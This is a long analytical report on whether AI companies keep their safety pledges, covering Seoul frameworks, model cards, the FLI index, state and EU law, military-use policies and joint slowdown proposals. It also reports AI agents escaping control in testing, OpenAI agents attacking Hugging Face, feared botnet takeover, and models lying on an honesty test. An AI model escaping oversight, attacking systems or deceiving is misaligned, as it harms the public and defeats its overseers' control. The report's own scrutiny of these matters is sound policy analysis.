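In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more companies joined them later. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

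Including xAI is generous, because its February draft was mostly placeholders and a fuller version appeared in August, six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that two other signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), had still not published a framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Their promises count as unfulfilled. Because the deadline was public, anyone could list the late companies the day after it passed, whereas nobody can say exactly when OpenAI fell behind on its 20 percent pledge.

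The deadline tested only whether a document existed, however. A company could meet it with a framework that committed it to very little.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers normally publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. Google said the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. But members of the public were already using the model, and for 22 days they could not read its safety test results. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

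OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

A further dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model since the update, which would mean people had used it for seven days before Google announced it.

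In all three cases the company avoided or postponed the duty to publish by describing the release as experimental, not frontier, or a version of an older model. A better promise would require the company to publish the card on the first day anyone outside the company can use the model, however it describes the release.

Vague wording causes the same problem in safety frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and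 Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

xAI had set itself a plainer rule. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

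xAI's number didn't stop the release, but it let outsiders see the discrepancy almost at once and forced the company to explain itself. Numbers have a weakness of their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time on the same test, just inside the limit. It may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed. An outside tester with fresh questions could tell the difference, but a company grading itself on a published test has little reason to look.

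### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year. Its summer 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies. The institute averaged these grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

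| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

As of 2 December 2026, the website of the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as the latest.

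The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pause depend on what competitors do. This is the index's most useful finding on durability, and it depends less on the panel's opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

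The grades do not show that Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, the general pause commitment, between the two editions. Its overall score fell by only 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from the C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a B-. The panel may have rewarded the new policy's detail and its provisions for outside review. The editions are also not perfectly comparable, because the institute added two indicators and a new panel member.

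Mistral objects that the method penalises open models. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. This fairly answers low marks for safeguards that a customer could add. But an open developer can write a framework as easily as a closed one, so the objection doesn't explain why Mistral had failed to publish the one it promised in Seoul.

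Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Two of the indicators give this complaint some support. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and the other is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. If all indicators were weighted equally, these two would make up about 3 percent of the total, too little to explain an F. But the reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much any indicator mattered.

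The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Employees could reveal some of what outsiders cannot check, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

### What happened in the chemical industry

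Chemical companies tried collective promises long before AI developers did. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry feared strict new laws. Its US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to take part. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. In its first decade, the programme did not require outside audits, and the association did not publish individual companies' results or expel members for falling short.

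King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members did better than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 firms. US law required these plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers did not have to rely on the programme's own account. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release. A plant that released 120 units against an estimate of 100 was dirtier than its peers, and if it later released 110 against the same estimate, it had improved.

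Pollution fell across the industry, but King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had sped up its members' progress. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms with higher emissions for their industry were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that an industry struggles to regulate itself without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership while leaving the effort to others.

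Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture, and they might have improved even more slowly without it. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for such differences and still found that members' plants released about 16 percent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

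The White House and Seoul commitments resemble early Responsible Care. Companies made them while governments were considering regulation, each company judged its own compliance, and nobody could fine or expel a signatory that did nothing. A weak company could also gain respectability by signing alongside stronger ones, as Mistral and xAI may have done in Seoul.

In other respects the chemical study fits AI poorly. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so journalists and watchdogs can follow each one closely, which they could not do with 1,500 chemical firms. The companies that signed the White House commitments first also scored best, whereas dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. That is only mildly reassuring, because the White House scores measure disclosure and the chemical data measured pollution. AI has no comparable measure of harm that companies must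 report in a standard form, and the most important harms may happen rarely or only once. Nearly all the leading Western developers signed the commitments, so there is no good group of non-signers to compare them with.

The study is therefore better evidence of how unsupervised programmes tend to fail than of how much any AI pledge has achieved. In the 2000s, the chemical association began requiring its members to get certified by outside auditors. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments included such a requirement for AI companies.

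## Outside force: laws that enforce pledges and governments that press against them

A legislature can add the penalties that voluntary programmes lack without writing the safety rules itself. It can require each company to publish its own rules and fine any company that doesn't follow them. Consumer law can also help enforce pledges, because a company that misdescribes its safety practices may be deceiving its customers. But governments also buy AI, and in 2026 the US Defense Department punished a company for keeping a pledge.

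### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on large developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

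The framework has to address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the safeguards that apply beyond them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The company sets its own policy on each subject. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

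Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group. Such a fine would rarely outweigh the gain from releasing a leading model on time, so the law probably deters companies more through bad publicity and the threat of investigation than through the fine itself.

Companies may still weaken their frameworks at any time, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it allows no delay.

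SB 53 closes some of the gaps that companies used in 2025. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be much harder to defend, since the law has no exception for releases that a company calls experimental. But it exempts access given mainly for evaluating a model, and a company might argue that a public preview serves that purpose.

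The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, so companies would find it harder to hide a breach with agreements like the ones OpenAI once gave departing employees.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and most other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only under strict conditions. OpenAI may therefore not have been required to report its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, even though it was the kind of failure lawmakers had in mind.

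### Alleged breaches

Fortune (2026) reported the first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 in February, six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke both the law and the company's own framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous.

The watchdog's next complaint relied less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy regulators and separate from its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promised to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without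 publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control, so OpenAI did not explain where the promised tiers are. If a court counted each of the four missing ratings as a separate violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $12 million.

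The California Attorney General's Office has since sued OpenAI under older laws. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but ignored its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

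Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case on 16 November. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with his office. OpenAI may have a fair point about the technical problem, but its reply does not address whether its assurances were true.

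Private groups are trying the same route. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeking a court order rather than money. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue over unlawful or deceptive business practices only if they have lost money or property. A charity whose complaint is about risk to the public may find that difficult to prove.

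### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and a final amendment followed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the law now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

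The main difference is who supervises the companies. New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A regulator with that power could define terms that companies have left vague, which a prosecutor who can only sue after the fact cannot do.

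The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with it. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to keep a safety framework, give the European Commission's AI Office the full text, and explain any later changes. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

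The strictest European duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which could affect a business decision in a way that California's penalty probably would not.

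| | What it enforces | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company's own framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company's own framework | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Begins 1 January 2027 |
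| EU AI Act | The Act's duties, which companies can meet by following the code | European Commission | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Honesty towards consumers | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then fines for disobeying it | In force since 1914; ban on deception added in 1938 |

The state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order by President Trump telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government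 block unsafe models. Such a law could protect the public better than the state laws it replaced. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-November.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a company's broken promise even without a law specific to AI. It enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which covers statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

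It has used this power against technology companies before. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The settlement carried no fine, but it bound Facebook to an order on its privacy practices, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Breaking a pledge can therefore become expensive, though in this case it took seven years.

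Deception law is harder to apply to a safety pledge than to a privacy promise, and it is better suited to secret breaches than to announced changes. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not use is making a false statement of fact. But if a company sincerely promises to pause and later announces that it has changed its mind, consumers who read the announcement are no longer being misled. The FTC would then have to show that the original promise was insincere, or that the company kept benefiting from it after abandoning it.

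In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had been investigating possible consumer protection violations since the summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so the inquiry does not show that either company deceived anyone.

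### Do penalties teach companies to promise less?

Critics of these laws argue that a company that can be fined for breaking its promises will make fewer of them. Under SB 53, a developer that sets a numerical limit on dishonesty, as xAI did in 2025, can be caught exceeding it, while one that says it "would strongly consider" pausing does not take that risk. The law may therefore discourage specific promises, which are the most useful kind.

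Some changes since the law passed in September 2025 fit this argument. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic ended its general commitment to pause. In December 2025 it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California, leaving its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI divided its documents similarly in May 2026. Separate documents let a company be cautious in the one that carries more legal risk and more ambitious in the other, though the ambitious one still carries some risk because the ban on misleading statements covers both.

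But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their safety frameworks between February and May 2025, months before SB 53 passed. Anthropic gave competition, not legal risk, as its main reason for ending the pause commitment.

OpenAI's newer framework is also broader than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its four categories of danger match those in the EU code, including loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework omits. So regulation led OpenAI to promise more about loss of control, although the company then failed to publish the ratings.

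On this evidence, the incentive described in the objection is real, but that does not show that the laws caused the retreat. The incentive is strongest when a law enforces whatever a company writes and sets no minimum. Lawmakers could reduce it by requiring every large developer to run certain tests or undergo an independent audit, so that a vague framework would no longer be the safest legally.

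SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The federal government can therefore sometimes use a contract to remove an AI company's legal duty to keep a safeguard.

### OpenAI and Google drop their military limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned using its models for "military and warfare". On 10 January, OpenAI replaced them with a shorter text that it described as clearer and more readable. Two days later, the news site The Intercept reported that the ban had been removed. The new policy still prohibited using the models to harm people or develop weapons.

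OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to protect important software, and it said the old policy had left the status of such projects unclear. This pledge counts as broken because OpenAI announced the change as a clarification without acknowledging that it weakened the policy, though its argument for an exception is reasonable. In December 2024 the company agreed to work on defences against drones with Anduril, a weapons maker, and in June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

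Google made its pledge under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. The new principles refer to human oversight and international law but do not rule out weapons. Google had said in 2018 that it might adapt its approach, and it published the replacement, so the pledge counts as amended with notice. This reading is generous because the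 post did not mention that the weapons ban was gone.

Military work had become more attractive, several competitors wanted it, and each company could drop its limits by editing a web page. Neither company is known to have faced an ultimatum.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already selling to the military when its dispute began. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers. Its contracts still barred the government from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

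In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

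Amodei argued that lawful uses of AI could still be dangerous. He said current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do for surveillance. For example, agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

The government held that elected officials and the law, not the company that sells a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary sympathetic to Hegseth, treats the central issue as reliability and argues that the Pentagon should not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A commander cannot easily replace a model mid-mission if its developer objects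 to how he is using it.

This is a strong argument for buying from another company but a weaker one for the supply chain label, which also affects contractors that use Claude in the department's systems. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and the department could have let the contract end without treating the company as a security threat. The government replies that the threat does not depend on bad intentions, because Anthropic can influence how its models behave after it has sold them.

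### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, summarises the results. In August a federal court in Northern California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one.

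The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by that law. The two courts disagreed about the government's conduct, but they ruled on separate orders, so Anthropic's win in California did not return it to the Pentagon's supply chain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the department "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

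The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November). If the ruling survives, any company that sells to the Pentagon will have to consider that refusing one use of its product could cost it much more than one contract.

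### Why Anthropic's limits held

Anthropic kept its two limits under pressure and accepted a heavy penalty for doing so. The company's character cannot be the whole explanation, because it gave up another safety pledge, its pause commitment, in the same week. That commitment ended on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth.

One difference is how much business was at stake. An indefinite pause could have stopped Anthropic from developing its main product, whereas the military limits put at risk only its sales to one important group of customers. Most of the company's business was elsewhere, and the dispute did not prevent its stock offering in November. A supplier that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same decision.

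Anthropic's limits were also narrow. Google had ruled out weapons in general and OpenAI had ruled out all military use, so both pledges blocked a large and growing market. Anthropic had already given up its broader restrictions, and its leaders probably cared most about the ones that remained, so their survival is less surprising.

The form of the pledge also mattered, because Anthropic's limits were in contracts and the Pentagon needed the company's agreement to remove them. Hegseth's deadline meant the company could not give way quietly. If Anthropic had signed, its staff and customers would have known when and why, and the next powerful customer would have learned that threats worked. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, changed their policies when they chose, with few people watching.

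Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Anthropic could control only the military's use of Claude, so its refusal had a limited effect on the government, which quickly turned to OpenAI.

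## Pledges made together: the 2026 promises to slow AI development

When one AI company holds back a dangerous model, its customers can go to a competitor that doesn't, as the Defense Department did. If the competitors promised to hold back too, none would lose customers to the others. In the second half of 2026, the heads of rival AI companies publicly supported a slower pace, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, but they promised very little slowing.

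### When a joint promise can hold

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each have a model that may be dangerous. Each can hold back until its safeguards are better, or race ahead. The tables below show invented payoffs for the two companies, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

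If company B holds back, company A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 3 each when they could have had 6 each. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

Racing alone would be less attractive if, for example, a company whose model caused a disaster faced lawsuits and a ban, while a shared delay left both companies with safer products.

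| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here A does best by matching B. A joint pledge can last without any penalty for breaking it, because neither company gains by racing while the other holds back. But a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so each needs some assurance that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives A an average payoff of 8*p*, and racing gives it 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above 0.6.

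Verification lowers that figure. If inspectors would quickly tell A that B had started racing, A could resume work and end up with 2 instead of 0, so it would need to be only a little over 33 percent sure that B would hold back. Early warning can even turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If B could respond so fast that A got only 5 from racing alone, A would prefer the 6 it gets when both hold back.

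Assurance is harder to achieve when more companies are involved. Suppose one company racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each of A's five rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is about 59 percent, just short of the 60 percent A needs without inspectors.

Outsiders can't tell which game AI companies are playing just from their refusal to slow down, because the companies would refuse in both. The evidence would be whether a company held back when it was confident that its rivals were doing so.

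### Why the companies can't simply agree

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to give each other this assurance. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce. Customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release nothing for six months, their customers could argue that the pause denied them better or cheaper models.

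A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Companies that agree to slow a technology down also give reason for suspicion. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American car makers for conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled.

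Companies have more freedom to share safety research, develop common tests or lobby the government together, and any of them can slow down on its own. Promising each other "we will wait if you wait", as an assurance game requires, is legally risky. Even offering this publicly could draw the attention of the Federal Trade Commission, which has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support" (Amodei, 2026). A voluntary accord with the president does not provide that support, because an exemption from antitrust law normally has to come from Congress.

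### What each party promised

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures by its own count. They warned that automated research could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

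The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game because companies that all want a slowdown may not slow down if none of them knows that the others want it too. Schulman also hoped that AI companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

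In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that companies could make good use of even an extra year or two because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show researchers how things go wrong.

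He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step straight away, whatever its rivals did, but the other two depended on other companies and governments.

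Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace. Their support made agreement among the leading companies more plausible, but they did not say when or by how much they would slow down, so they had not pledged any specific action.

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

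- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it could assist with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, or hack into systems on its own.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

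The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The outside auditor improves on the 2023 White House commitments, under which companies judged their own compliance. But the accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino mentions no deadline and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. A company can also weaken an audit by choosing a friendly auditor, and an independent committee may have little power at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

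None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Nvidia, which sells more chips when its customers train more models, could therefore sign without hurting its sales. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and control the pace of the most advanced models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had stopped imposing a similar rule on itself in February, but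 this one would apply to everyone.

| Who | What they promised to do themselves | What they supported or asked others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | Nothing | US support for tools that would make a slowdown possible |
| Amodei, for Anthropic, 12 September | Admit embedded evaluators | Common standards, limits on pace, international coordination |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September | The accord's four layers, through their companies | A slower pace |
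| Six companies, 29 September | Four layers of checks and regular meetings | Possibly, laws at a later date |
| Amodei, for Anthropic, 30 November | A waiting period, as an experiment; a longer training delay if needed | Federal legislation |

The table lists no promise to hold back if the others do. The joint pledge covers audits, and only Anthropic's own measures slow anything down. Even these voluntary measures are not firm commitments. Amodei describes them as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

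### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators are the most useful of these promises for checking the rest. Under Amodei's plan, they would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator working on site might notice a training run that the company had left out of its report.

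Amodei wrote that by late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also let METR, the nonprofit that reviewed its August risk report, examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders could not have learned this from Anthropic's release dates. Disclosing it was not a hard test of the company's openness, though, because investors may have welcomed news that its development was speeding up.

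Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, because they have legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. The evaluators would be much harder to ignore if their contracts let them publish a warning without Anthropic's approval and required the company to announce it if it ended the arrangement.

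The other companies that signed the accord have promised something weaker. An auditor could plausibly meet its terms by visiting once a year and confirming that the company's controls work as designed, without assessing whether they are the right ones. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every leading developer, so he evidently does not expect the accord to be enough.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

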